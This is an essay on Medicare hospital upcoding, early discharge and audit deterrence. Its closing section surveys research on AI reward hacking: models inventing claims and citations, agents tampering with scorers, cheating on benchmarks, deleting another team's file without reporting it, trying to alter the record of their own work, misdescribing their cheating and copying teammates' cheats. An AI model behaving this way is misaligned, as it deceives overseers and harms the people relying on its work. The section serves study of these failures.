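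Moving patients between levels can make the average stay fall much more at every level than it does overall. Suppose three patients at the middle level stay 3, 4 and 5 days, and two at the top level stay 7 and 8. If the hospital moves the five-day patient up, the middle average falls from 4 to 3.5 days and the top average from 7.5 to 6.7, although nobody's stay has changed. So the figures are good evidence that hospitals relabeled patients, but they don't show whether the new labels were wrong.

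The Inspector General's other warning signs are weaker evidence. Almost 30 percent of the top-level stays were more than 20 percent shorter than the average for their DRG. But where the average is four days, any three-day stay counts as short, and many honestly coded patients go home after three days. Fifty-four percent of the top-level stays reached that level because of a single diagnosis, which added about $10 billion to what Medicare paid. All of it would be overpayment only if every one of those diagnoses was wrong.

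The auditors recommended that Medicare review the charts of suspicious stays. Medicare's administrators did not agree, saying it would take more work to determine which changes were upcoding. The auditors replied that they were recommending that work.

Clustering just past a payment threshold is harder to explain innocently, as with the spike in discharges from long-term care hospitals and the German newborns' recorded weights. But the method works only where the price jumps at some point on a scale, and DRGs depend mostly on diagnoses, which a patient either has or doesn't. Clustering can also show roughly how many cases hospitals moved, but not which ones.

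Auditors can also look for hospitals that bill one diagnosis unusually often. According to *OIG report finds DRG 014 overpayment trend*, the Inspector General's staff searched for hospitals where DRG 014, which mostly covers strokes, made up a large share of stays in 1996 and had grown significantly since 1993. They found 35 such hospitals out of 4,883, with 1,403 more cases than the national norm. At an average difference of $1,716 per case, the potential overpayment was $2.4 million. The staff referred all 35 hospitals to investigators. A hospital that had just opened a stroke unit could look the same, and if all hospitals exaggerated a little, the norm would rise and none would stand out.

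### Ranking the suspects by computer

Statistical models combine many such clues to rank claims or hospitals for audit. Rosenberg and colleagues published an early one in 2000. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022) describes it as estimating the probability that a claim has the wrong DRG. Crawford and Petela describe it as predicting whether an audit took place, which is different because auditors don't choose claims at random. Neither account gives a success rate for the claims the model picked.

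Crawford and Petela tested a second model of their own on 20,086 emergency-room claims that reviewers had already examined. The model predicted how much reviewing each claim would save. Reviewing the 10% of claims it ranked highest would have saved $21.6 million, compared with $15.4 million for the 10% with the largest bills. This kind of validation is useful, but a model that learns from past reviews will tend to miss whatever the reviewers missed.

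Shekhar and colleagues avoided this problem by using no past audits to build their ranking. They took Medicare's 2017 hospital claims and looked for hospitals with high spending given their patients' medical histories, rare patterns of diagnosis codes, or costlier DRGs than similar hospitals. The last comparison works like this. In 2019, Medicare paid $8,505, $5,691 or $4,175 for pneumonia, depending on severity. If a hospital puts 60, 30 and 10 percent of its pneumonia patients in the three levels, and similar hospitals put 40, 40 and 20 percent, its excess per patient is

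0.2 × $8,505 − 0.1 × $5,691 − 0.1 × $4,175 = $714

Shekhar and colleagues checked the combined ranking against Justice Department press releases about fraud. The releases named about one in 20 hospitals nationwide, but 21 of the top 50 hospitals in the ranking. Ranking hospitals by their average payment did about half as well overall.

That is impressive for a method that never saw an example of fraud, but it doesn't test whether the model finds upcoding, because the press releases also cover other offenses, such as kickbacks. The top-ranked hospital had settled with the Justice Department over conduct that didn't match what the model had flagged. The press releases also leave out any fraud that prosecutors didn't find or pursue, so some of the other 29 hospitals may have been guilty too. Only an audit of charts from the top 50 and from a random 50 could show how many were upcoding.

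### Who exaggerates, and who has sicker patients?

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, tackle the problem that a high rate of diagnosis may be honest. They had Medicare's private insurers in mind. In their model, an insurer chooses the rate of diagnosis to report by maximizing

payout(reported rate) − λ × cost(reported rate − true rate)

where λ is the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. They prove that nobody can calculate λ without knowing the true rate, but that it is possible to rank insurers by it.

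In their example, the payout equals the reported rate and the cost is λ times the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer exaggerates by 1/(2λ). One insurer has a λ of 10, and 5 percent of its members have the illness, but it reports 10 percent. Another has a λ of 30 and a true rate of 12 percent, and it reports 13.7 percent. An auditor who looked only at the reported rates would investigate the second insurer, although the first exaggerates three times as much. The auditor should instead estimate what both would report for the same patients. If the true rate were 5 percent for both, the first would report 10 percent and the second would report 6.7 percent.

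Chang and colleagues validated the method mainly on simulated data with 20 invented insurers. When the insurers' members differed a lot in health, seven audits guided by the method caught an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders, compared with 52 percent for a method that looks for outliers. When the members did not differ, the new method had no advantage.

Their test on real Medicare claims is much weaker. It ranked states, not insurers or hospitals, by how often people received a diabetes diagnosis. The ranking had a correlation of 0.29 (p = 0.036) with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that were for-profit. But they had compared the ranking with 104 statistics about the states, and about five of those would look significant by chance alone. The method also assumes that exaggeration explains any difference left after adjusting for patients' recorded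 characteristics, so a hospital that was better at finding diabetes would appear to be exaggerating.

### Years between the change and the finding

The table shows how long researchers and auditors took to publish three of the main findings about PPS:

| Finding | Data from | Published | Time since PPS began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding changes had raised the case-mix index | 1981 to September 1984 | 1985 | About 2 years |
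| Coding errors favored hospitals | October 1984 to March 1985 | February 1988 | 4 years, 4 months |
| More patients left in unstable condition | 1981–82 and 1985–86 | 1990 | About 7 years |

Carter and Ginsburg were quickest because they used bills and summaries of hospital stays that others had already collected. But in the late 1980s, Medicare still needed about six months after the end of a year to assemble that year's bills.

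The recoding study took longer because the auditors asked for the charts more than a year after the last patient had gone home, and published the results about a year and a half after that. Because of the delay, Medicare's administrators could reasonably reply that the data came from a time when hospitals were still learning the system, and that some of the coding conventions had changed since. The HHS Office of Inspector General published its review of the quality of care in July 1989, 17 months after the coding results.

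Early discharge took longest to detect because it required new data. Auditors found upcoding by comparing two existing records, the claim and the chart, but the RAND and UCLA researchers had to build their own measures from thousands of charts. They could include patients from before PPS only because hospitals had kept the old charts, and by 1985 it was too late to ask patients from 1981 how they had managed at home.

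## Did auditing change what hospitals did?

Medicare had paid for miscoded stays long before auditors published their first recoding results. An audit can recover that money, deter hospitals from claiming it again, or show the payer which rule to change. The evidence is strongest for deterrence. Coding errors stopped favoring hospitals within about four years, and a later program that paid auditors a commission led hospitals to admit fewer patients for short stays. But each time Medicare rewrote its price list, hospitals had new reasons to recode.

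### The same audit on stays from 1988

The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated its blinded recoding on 2,451 charts from a random sample of 1988 hospital stays across the country. Hospitals had assigned the wrong DRG in 14.7 percent of the charts, and 50.7 percent of the errors favored the hospital, compared with 61.7 percent in the first study.

Error rates fell by about 4 percentage points, from a reweighted 18.4 percent in the first study to 14.7 percent in the later one. The auditors' comparison showed a drop of about 6 points because it used the first study's original rate of 20.8 percent. Medicare's administrators objected, and the reweighted rate is the fairer baseline. The 4-point drop is still far more than chance would produce.

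It matters more which errors disappeared. If the 61.7 percent also holds for the reweighted sample, the numbers of errors per 100 stays were

| | 1984–85 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the hospital | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Favored Medicare | 7.0 | 7.2 |

So the whole improvement came from a drop in errors that had overpaid the hospital. Ordinary learning should have reduced errors in both directions, and a hospital learning for its own benefit would have started with those that underpaid it.

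Correcting the 1988 codes would have raised the case-mix index by 0.0023, so hospitals had slightly underbilled, by $69.8 million out of $52 billion nationally. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives a standard error of 0.0070, three times the estimate, so hospitals could still have been overstating the index by nearly 1 percent. The auditors' conclusion that they had seen "DRG creep eliminated" is therefore too strong. They also used "creep" only for improper coding. Carter, Newhouse and Relles found that real change explained just half of the rise in reported illness between 1987 and 1988, so hospitals were still describing patients in costlier terms. Recoding doesn't catch this if the chart supports the codes.

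### Who deserves the credit?

The recoders also noted where each error arose. If a claim had several faults, they counted only the earliest one in the process, so these figures may understate the billing departments' part:

| Cause | Errors | Favored the hospital | Favored Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician gave the wrong diagnosis or procedure | 227 | 98 (43.2%) | 129 |
| Billing department put the wrong diagnosis first | 96 | 64 (66.7%) | 32 |
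| Wrong code number, or other | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| All | 361 | 183 (50.7%) | 178 |

Physicians' errors cost hospitals money, while billing departments' reordering of diagnoses made them money. The billing result is more than three standard errors from an even split, but the physician result is only about two, so it could more easily be due to chance.

The HHS Office of Inspector General attributed physicians' caution to the *attestation*, the signed statement that their diagnoses were correct. It thought Peer Review Organizations, the physician-run groups that checked charts for Medicare, had been less successful at restraining billing departments. In the journal version of the study, Hsia (1992) wrote only that attestation "may have deterred" upcoding by physicians.

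Even that may give the signature too much credit. Fuchs (1984), in *DRG Validation Rules Published*, told hospitals' record departments that the new separate attestation would take effect on October 1, 1984, just as the period covered by the first recoding study began. Physicians were signing in both periods, so the signature can explain the improvement only if they took it more seriously in the second. Physicians also did not become more accurate, since their errors affected about 9 in 100 stays in both periods. A simpler explanation for why these errors favored Medicare is that a busy physician is more likely to forget a complication than to invent one.

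The Peer Review Organizations were also active in both periods, and most of the DRG changes they made in the first period were wrong. Reviewers who make mistakes can still deter miscoding, because a hospital may code more carefully if it knows someone will check. But reviewers covered the whole country, so there are no unreviewed hospitals to compare with to test for this effect.

Medicare's administrators credited the improvement to their own training efforts and hospitals' growing experience, as well as to the reviewers. Experience alone doesn't explain well why the improvement was one-sided. Training explains it somewhat better, if it taught billing staff which diagnosis the rules required them to list first.

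The rules had also changed. From October 1987, Medicare stopped counting some secondary diagnoses as complications for certain principal diagnoses, which would have removed some overpayments even if nobody had coded differently. Medicare also dropped the rule that put patients over 69 in the better-paid group. That would have added some overpayments, because an error about these patients' complications could now change the payment. In 1986 Congress had also strengthened the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. The direction of the improvement suggests that oversight or tighter rules contributed more than practice did, but two national snapshots can't separate their effects.

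### Auditors on commission

*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2024) provides much better evidence of deterrence, because some hospitals in the study faced more auditing than others. Under the Recovery Audit Contractor program, Medicare hired four private firms, each covering its own region of the country. A firm received 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments it corrected, after any appeals.

In 2011 Medicare allowed the firms to challenge hospital stays as unnecessary. It was concerned about stays of two days or less, for which a hospital generally collects the full DRG price. A firm's software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or coder usually read the chart. That year, reviewers found an overpayment in 37 percent of the cases they read, an underpayment in 6 percent, and nothing wrong in the rest.

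The firms picked claims that looked wrong, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would confuse the effect of auditing with the reasons for it. Shi instead compared 510 hospitals near the regional borders with neighbors within 100 miles on the other side. For example, auditors examined 1.44 percent of stays at one hospital in Oklahoma and an average of 5.42 percent at its neighbors in Kansas. To exclude differences caused by a hospital's own conduct, she predicted its audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

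Where the audit rate in 2011 was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012 and had 4.6 percent fewer short stays. For an average hospital, the extra auditing had these effects by 2015:

- Medicare paid the firms $88,000 in commissions.
- It recovered $232,000, after returning much of what it had reclaimed in a settlement over appeals.
- It saved $2.08 million in total, including payments for stays that no longer took place.

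That is about $24 saved for each dollar of commission, or $29 if Medicare had kept everything it reclaimed. Deterrence accounts for 89 percent of the $24 and 72 percent of the $29. Medicare's evaluation of the program counted only the recovered payments, so it left out most of the savings.

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-time increase in administrative costs in 2011, probably partly to buy software that checks whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria for admission. Adding hospitals' compliance costs to the commissions lowers the return to about $3.80 to $4.70 per dollar. This is the return to Medicare, not to society, because some of Medicare's savings were income that hospitals lost.

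Shi concludes that the effect lasted after Medicare scaled back the audits in 2014. This is fairly clear for short stays, which were still 2.4 percent lower that year. For all admissions, the estimates for 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

### When a refund is enough to deter

The contractors imposed no penalty beyond taking back the payment. Losing the payment can still deter an unnecessary admission, because the hospital has already spent money on the patient. Suppose an admission brings in $5,000 and costs $4,000. The hospital gains $1,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $4,000 if it doesn't, so the admission loses money on average once the chance of losing the payment exceeds 20 percent.

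A false code is different because it costs the hospital almost nothing to add. If an invented complication raises the payment for a broken hip by $1,686 and an auditor takes back the extra money, the hospital is no worse off than if it had coded honestly, apart from the paperwork. Even with a 90 percent chance of detection, the hospital would still gain on average. To deter upcoding, a payer needs to charge a penalty on top of the refund.

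Still, the audits may have affected coding a little. Shi found that heavily audited hospitals reported fewer diagnoses per stay, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. Hospitals may have coded more cautiously, perhaps because they didn't know which claims auditors would challenge, and an auditor who reviews a chart for one reason can find a different problem in it.

### Did the audits keep out patients who needed a bed?

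A 2013 change to the program made it possible to study patients. Contractors could no longer challenge a stay as unnecessary if the patient had spent two midnights in the hospital, counting from arrival in the emergency room. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, but one who arrives at 1 a.m. needs 47. Patients who arrived just after midnight therefore became riskier for hospitals to admit than those who arrived just before.

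Shi compared the two groups in Florida. After the change, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later arrivals and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation, which counts as outpatient care. For patients of medium severity, admissions fell by as much as 5 points, or a quarter. Patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in this group.

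That is good evidence against widespread harm, but weaker evidence against harm to a few. If one in ten of the patients who missed admission came back because of it, return visits would rise by 0.07 percentage points from about 29 percent, too small a change to notice. Even in the group with the largest drop in admissions, the rise would be only 0.5 points. The Florida data also don't record deaths after discharge. National Medicare data showed no increase in deaths among emergency patients, but Shi treats this result as only suggestive because those data identify emergency visits unreliably.

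Most patients who were not admitted still got a bed and some care, so the change was milder than being sent home. Medicare's net saving therefore depends on what it paid for their observation care.

### Whistleblowers and the Tenet case

The False Claims Act provides the penalty that the contractors lacked. Anyone who knowingly submits a false bill to the government can owe three times the loss, and a private person who sues on the government's behalf receives a share of the money recovered. An employee may also know things that aren't in any chart, such as an instruction to exaggerate a diagnosis.

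Shi cites an estimate by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis that whistleblower suits deterred $7 of spending for each dollar of settlements. The contractors' audits deterred about $8 for each dollar recovered, or under $3 if the money refunded in the settlement is still counted as recovered. Neither method clearly deters more per dollar recovered. Whistleblowers are likely to be least useful against practices that everyone in the billing office considers normal, and the law doesn't apply to a generous billing code that the patient's chart supports.

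Hospitals can also increase what Medicare pays them without changing a diagnosis. To decide whether a stay is costly enough for an outlier payment, Medicare multiplies the hospital's charges by a ratio of costs to charges from older reports. A hospital that doubles its list prices will appear to have doubled its costs until newer reports lower the ratio, which can take two years or more. In 2002, several hospitals in the Tenet chain were accused of overbilling Medicare for heart surgery in this way.

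Baser, Fan and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier Payments For Cardiac Surgery And Hospital Quality*, followed Medicare patients who had coronary bypass operations. The share with an outlier payment fell from 12.5 percent in 2002 to 8.6 percent in 2003 and 6.9 percent in 2004. The government fined Tenet and private parties sued it, which may have made other hospitals more cautious.

But in 2003 Medicare also closed a loophole that had let hospitals with very high charges use their state's average ratio instead of their own, and it raised the amount by which costs had to exceed the normal payment from $21,025 to $33,560. The higher threshold would have eliminated many outlier payments even if every hospital had been honest. Baser and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the fines, so we can learn little about deterrence from the fall. By 2006 the share was back up to 9.0 percent.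 Bad care may explain some of the remaining outlier payments, since 10.8 percent of patients at the lowest-quality hospitals had them, compared with 6.7 percent at the best.

### Why upcoding came back

The even balance of errors in 1988 was fragile because it depended on physicians' underbilling. If their 227 errors had split evenly between favoring and hurting the hospital, about 55 percent of all errors would have favored the hospital, even if the billing department had changed nothing. A hospital could cause this shift honestly by reminding physicians to record every complication. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that the balance might not continue. Medicare relaxed the attestation requirement in 1995.

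The 1988 audit also came too early to show how hospitals would respond to the end of the age rule. Its sample ended fifteen months after the new price list took effect, and that list had greatly increased the payment for a recorded complication. Dafny's study of that change suggests hospitals learned the new prices well.

Medicare gave hospitals another new price list in 2007–08, when it introduced severity levels. A conference paper, *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018), compared hospitals' average weights under the new groups with what they would have been under the old ones. Patients appeared 4 to 6 percent sicker under the new groups. According to the paper, this preliminary result is only suggestive of upcoding, because patients may have needed more care. Weights also tended to be higher where the price gap between severity levels was wider, as one would expect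 if hospitals were responding to the money.

The recovery auditors mostly looked for unnecessary admissions rather than coding errors. A hospital must repay the full amount for an unnecessary admission but only part of it for a coding error, and only about 5 percent of the audits led to partial repayment. Stays at the highest severity level kept increasing both when the program was at its peak and after Medicare cut it back. So the program may have been good at preventing unnecessary stays while hospitals coded the remaining patients more aggressively.

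### Cutting the price for everyone

Medicare can recover the cost of changed coding without working out who was responsible. When it introduced the severity levels, it planned to lower hospital rates by 4.8 percent over three years to offset the growth in coding it expected. Congress reduced the early cuts, and in 2012 it ordered Medicare to recover $11 billion in past overpayments by lowering future rates.

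Such an offset protects the budget but leaves the incentive in place. Suppose two hospitals of the same size each receive $100 million, and one raises its case-mix index by 20 percent through coding alone. To keep the total at $200 million, Medicare has to cut its price by about 9 percent:

- Hospital with more aggressive coding: $120 million / 1.10 = $109.1 million
- Hospital with unchanged coding: $100 million / 1.10 = $90.9 million

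The first hospital's gain comes out of the second hospital's payments, and the second can recover the money only by coding more aggressively too. With thousands of hospitals, one hospital's restraint barely changes the size of the cut.

### Taking a diagnosis out of the formula

A more targeted remedy is to stop paying for the codes that are easiest to inflate. Medicare has tried this with the private insurers in Medicare Advantage. Its 2024 changes removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from the payment formula and gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them.

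Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, argue that ease of inflation is not a good enough reason to remove a diagnosis. In their model, an insurer exaggerates a diagnosis until the extra payment no longer covers the rising cost of exaggerating further. In the simplest case, with a payment weight θ and an ease of exaggeration k, the results are

- exaggeration = kθ
- overpayment = θ × kθ = kθ²

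Halving the weight cuts the overpayment to a quarter, because the insurer exaggerates half as much and earns half as much from each exaggeration. If the diagnosis predicts a patient's cost well, shrinking its weight may be better than dropping the diagnosis. Dropping it makes more sense if the formula can use a related measure that is harder to inflate. Dropping it may also be better if the remaining diagnoses differ greatly in how easily insurers can inflate them, since the method shrinks all the weights with a single setting.

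Kaur and colleagues tested this on a version of the Medicare Advantage formula with simulated upcoding. An earlier proposal would have removed the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to insurers' extra coding. Their method kept some of those diagnoses and predicted costs better after upcoding. But the payer needs data from before the manipulation and some idea of how easily insurers can inflate each code. Lowering a diagnosis's weight also pays insurers less for covering people who really have the illness, and insurers may then try to avoid them.

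Payers still need audits after they change the formula. Kaur and colleagues suggest targeting audits at the diagnoses that the payer has to keep in the formula, because audits make those diagnoses more expensive to inflate.

### Medicare Advantage audits in 2026

Federal auditors are still finding overpayments years after the government made them. In September 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General released audits of HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin, plans run by the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the auditors found the two plans had overcharged the government by almost $180 million over two years, beginning in 2020.

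That is about $90 million a year from only two plans. But Kaur and colleagues cite a MedPAC projection that upcoding in Medicare Advantage would cost $40 billion in 2025, more than 400 times as much. Auditors would have to find similar sums at many plans to recover most of it, so enforcement has to work mainly through deterrence. An insurer that expects, at worst, to return the money five years later has little reason to code differently, because it can use the money until then.

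## Do AI agents neglect what is not checked in the same way?

Under a fixed price, hospitals described their patients in terms that paid more (upcoding), and they shortened stays when the harm would appear only after discharge. AI models clearly do something like upcoding. In experiments from 2026, they added false details and references that would impress a careless grader. There is much less evidence that they quietly drop work nobody scores. They may do this less often than hospitals did, or researchers may have missed it, since most have looked for cheating rather than omissions. In hospitals, too, early discharge took longer to come to light than upcoding.

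### Double credit for detail

The cleanest experiment comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The method was *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score had three main parts, each between 0 and 1:

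- detail: the number of checkable claims in the paragraph, divided by 15 and capped at 1
- correctness: the share of those claims that the opening of the person's Wikipedia page supports
- quality: another model's rating of the answer

In one version the three parts counted equally. In the other, detail counted double, and nothing else changed. The two right-hand columns are averages over ten training runs:

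| | Before training | Equal weights | Detail counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Claims per biography (estimate) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Supported claims (estimate) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The estimates in the last two rows come from the average scores, so they are only approximate.

When detail earned double credit, the model made three times as many claims as before and got a smaller share of them right. It padded its paragraphs with exact dates, award years and names of institutions, which sounded plausible but were often wrong. The number of supported claims rose from about 1.0 to 1.6, but they were mixed in with about 13 unsupported ones. With equal weights, training more than doubled the share of correct claims, so training for a score does not by itself damage accuracy.

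This is not quite neglect of something unchecked, because the program checked every claim. Correctness suffered because it earned too little compared with detail, as the distortion index would lead us to expect. Take a paragraph with six claims, three of them supported, and add an invented one. Leaving quality aside, the score changes by

- equal weights: 1/15 − (3/6 − 3/7) = −0.005
- detail counts double: 2/15 − (3/6 − 3/7) = +0.062

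So doubling one weight turns a slight loss into a clear gain.

Equal weights protected correctness less than the table suggests. If the model kept inventing claims until it had 15, still with only three supported, detail would rise by 0.6 and correctness would fall by only 0.3, so the padded paragraph would win even with equal weights. In the actual results, the padded biographies got 1.46 on the equally weighted score, while those from the model trained on that score got about 1.40. That model may not have found the higher-scoring strategy in 200 steps of training.

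The checker treated a true fact as unsupported if the Wikipedia excerpt left it out, so the real accuracy was probably somewhat higher than the table shows. People who reviewed a sample of the checker's verdicts agreed with 88.5 percent of them. The model also could easily add claims but could not look anything up, which gave it an unusually strong incentive to invent them. Hospital coders can similarly add a diagnosis in a minute but have no way to change the patient's actual condition.

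### Invented citations

Language models also invent court cases and scientific papers. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training causes this by rewarding answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi registered the predictions publicly before querying any model, so the results could not influence the choice of hypothesis.

The study tested twelve versions of openly available models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some were *base* models, which have only learned to continue text. Others had gone through *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after.

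Naboulsi then changed only the prompt. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. With three more models, the difference was 41.5 points. Post-trained models might have been writing longer answers with more room for mistakes, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for length without citations. The request for citations still had an additional effect of 28.4 points, or 12.6 points in the analysis as originally registered.

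The main registered prediction was that post-training would increase invented citations most where the incentive to invent them is strongest, as it should if reward causes them. To test this, the study included some questions about real but little-cited work and others that had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to know the right reference in either case, but an honest answer would differ between the two. But the increase did not follow the predicted pattern. With twelve models, the study had about a one-in-four chance of missing an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, that chance fell to about one in six, and the estimate was slightly negative.

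Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Post-trained models may invent citations because users ask for citations and the models have learned to comply. They also cite more, which gives them more opportunities to invent. In another experiment, a scoring model given only the surface features of citations rated the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, mostly because they contained more citations. A grader who counted sources without checking them would therefore reward invented ones, but we don't know whether any grader did this during these models' training.

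The same doubt arose when a longer claim form led hospitals to record more diagnoses. Those extra diagnoses may well have been accurate, but an invented court case is false whatever caused it. To settle the question for citations, someone would have to change only the reward during training, as Wong and colleagues did for biographies.

### How often current agents cheat

Both experiments tested models that write a single answer. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, so it has more ways to go wrong.

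The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, using 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times and counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. Of the 20 models covered, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

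The differences among the best models mean little. A model would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Every model faced the same scenarios, so a model with a high rate can't blame its caseload, as a hospital could. Models from a single company also varied widely. Google's ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as its successor. (Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.)

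A developer's audit of its own agent produced a far lower figure. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, Accio Team (2026) checked 4,352 runs of a model for office work and confirmed cheating in four, about one in 1,100. All four were attempts at the same task, and the developers blame defects in their tasks and grading more than the model. Both results fit the hospital record. Long-term care hospitals gamed the threshold day because the rule made it profitable, but for-profit hospitals did so much more than nonprofit ones. Cheating by agents likewise seems to depend on both the flaws in the task and the model.

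The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of cybersecurity skills without prompting any model to cheat. It used an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the testers asked the models about the cheating afterward, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

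Complaints from ordinary use show a different pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by users, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. Only 6.0 percent concern reward hacking, and 2.4 percent concern faking a metric. The largest named category is overeagerness, at 43.4 percent, and 17.2 percent of the reports describe destructive actions. In their overeagerness, agents look more like hospitals before 1983, which lost no money by ordering another test.

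Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. The reports also include only what users noticed. A user will notice if an agent deletes a folder, but may never learn that it skipped a check.

### Upcoding or early discharge?

Hospitals misreported their work when they upcoded, and they cut work that did not affect their payment when they discharged patients early. Some agents have done both in a single run. Faisal describes one whose task was to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The deletion resembles early discharge because it met the stated goal and left someone else with the damage, while the failure to file a report is closer to misreporting.

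Upcoding usually leaves the medical chart unchanged, but AI agents can go further. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that researched ways to alter the record of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would inspect it.

| Case | What the score or task asked for | What suffered | Closest hospital behavior |
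|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Many claims | Their accuracy | Upcoding |
| Citations | Sources | Whether the sources exist | Upcoding, if reward is the cause |
| Shared storage | Free space | Another team's file | Early discharge |
| UK cybersecurity tests | Reaching a goal | The rules, and the model's later account | Upcoding, as far as the account goes |
| OpenAI agents | Passing the scorer | The record of the work | Falsifying the chart |

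Early discharge has only one row, and even the agent in that row did something harmful rather than leaving something out. The audits' definitions help explain why. The Accio Team do not count incomplete work as reward hacking unless the agent uses it to influence the grading. AISI looks for actions that are outside the permitted scope or that the rules prohibit. An agent that does two thirds of the job carefully and then stops passes both audits. Medicare's coding audits missed early discharge for a similar reason.

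There is some evidence that an agent's behavior can change a lot without affecting its score. During one of the Accio Team's training runs, the reward stayed flat for a long time while the way the agent combined its tools varied considerably. The change was apparently harmless, and the reward later improved. Someone who followed only the reward would have missed this change, and could miss a harmful one too.

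### Who writes the record?

Several people write in a medical chart. A physician may write that a patient is ready to go home on the same day a nurse records a fever. This is partly why researchers could still identify, years later, patients who had been discharged while unstable.

An AI agent often does the work and writes the only account of it that anyone reads. If it skips a step and leaves that step out of its summary, there is no separate record, like a nurse's note, to show the omission. The Accio Team's graders therefore assess the files the agent produced, the final state of the systems it used and a log of its actions, and give no weight to its claim that it has finished. A log can be more complete than any patient's chart because it can include every command, but an auditor still has to know which commands should be there to notice that any are missing.

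Clinicians also have professional duties. A nurse who thinks a patient is too ill to leave can object, and she could lose her license for falsifying a chart. An agent faces no such penalty, and it holds back only as far as its training and instructions lead it to. Adding more agents may not help, because they can copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate get away with a cheat, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

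Gaming also increased at long-term care hospitals after a large chain bought them. But that took new owners and new bonuses, whereas the agents only had to see the cheat.

### Experiments nobody could run on hospitals

Researchers can give an AI model the same task repeatedly and change one thing at a time, whereas a hospital can't discharge the same patient twice under two different prices. Wong and colleagues changed one weight in the score, Naboulsi changed the prompt, and Vaid changed the label on a teammate's cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in command-line tasks, so that a program can reliably detect whether the agent took them. Medicare's auditors couldn't be as certain, because they had only the chart to go by.

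A few test runs will often miss rare behavior. An agent that cheats in 5 percent of runs has a 77 percent chance of not cheating in any of five runs. If it cheats once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Some models also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use.

The AI evidence therefore establishes causes better than the hospital evidence does, but it tells us less about consequences. RAND and UCLA researchers tracked deaths for 180 days after admission. Tests of agents generally end when the run ends, so they can't detect harm that appears weeks later, which is the kind hospitals were most willing to risk.

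### Selection and motive

Hospital managers can read a price list, work out what pays and tell their staff. Training can also shift an agent's behaviour toward what is rewarded, without anyone intending it. The Accio Team describe a task that an agent can't complete properly because the tool it needs doesn't work. In a few attempts, the agent reads the database behind the tool instead, and the grader accepts the answer. The task then looks difficult but solvable, so developers select it for training, which makes the workaround more common.

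This kind of selection can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. That was easy with the biography model, because about three quarters of its claims lacked support before training. A consultant, by contrast, can persuade a hospital to adopt a practice it has never tried.

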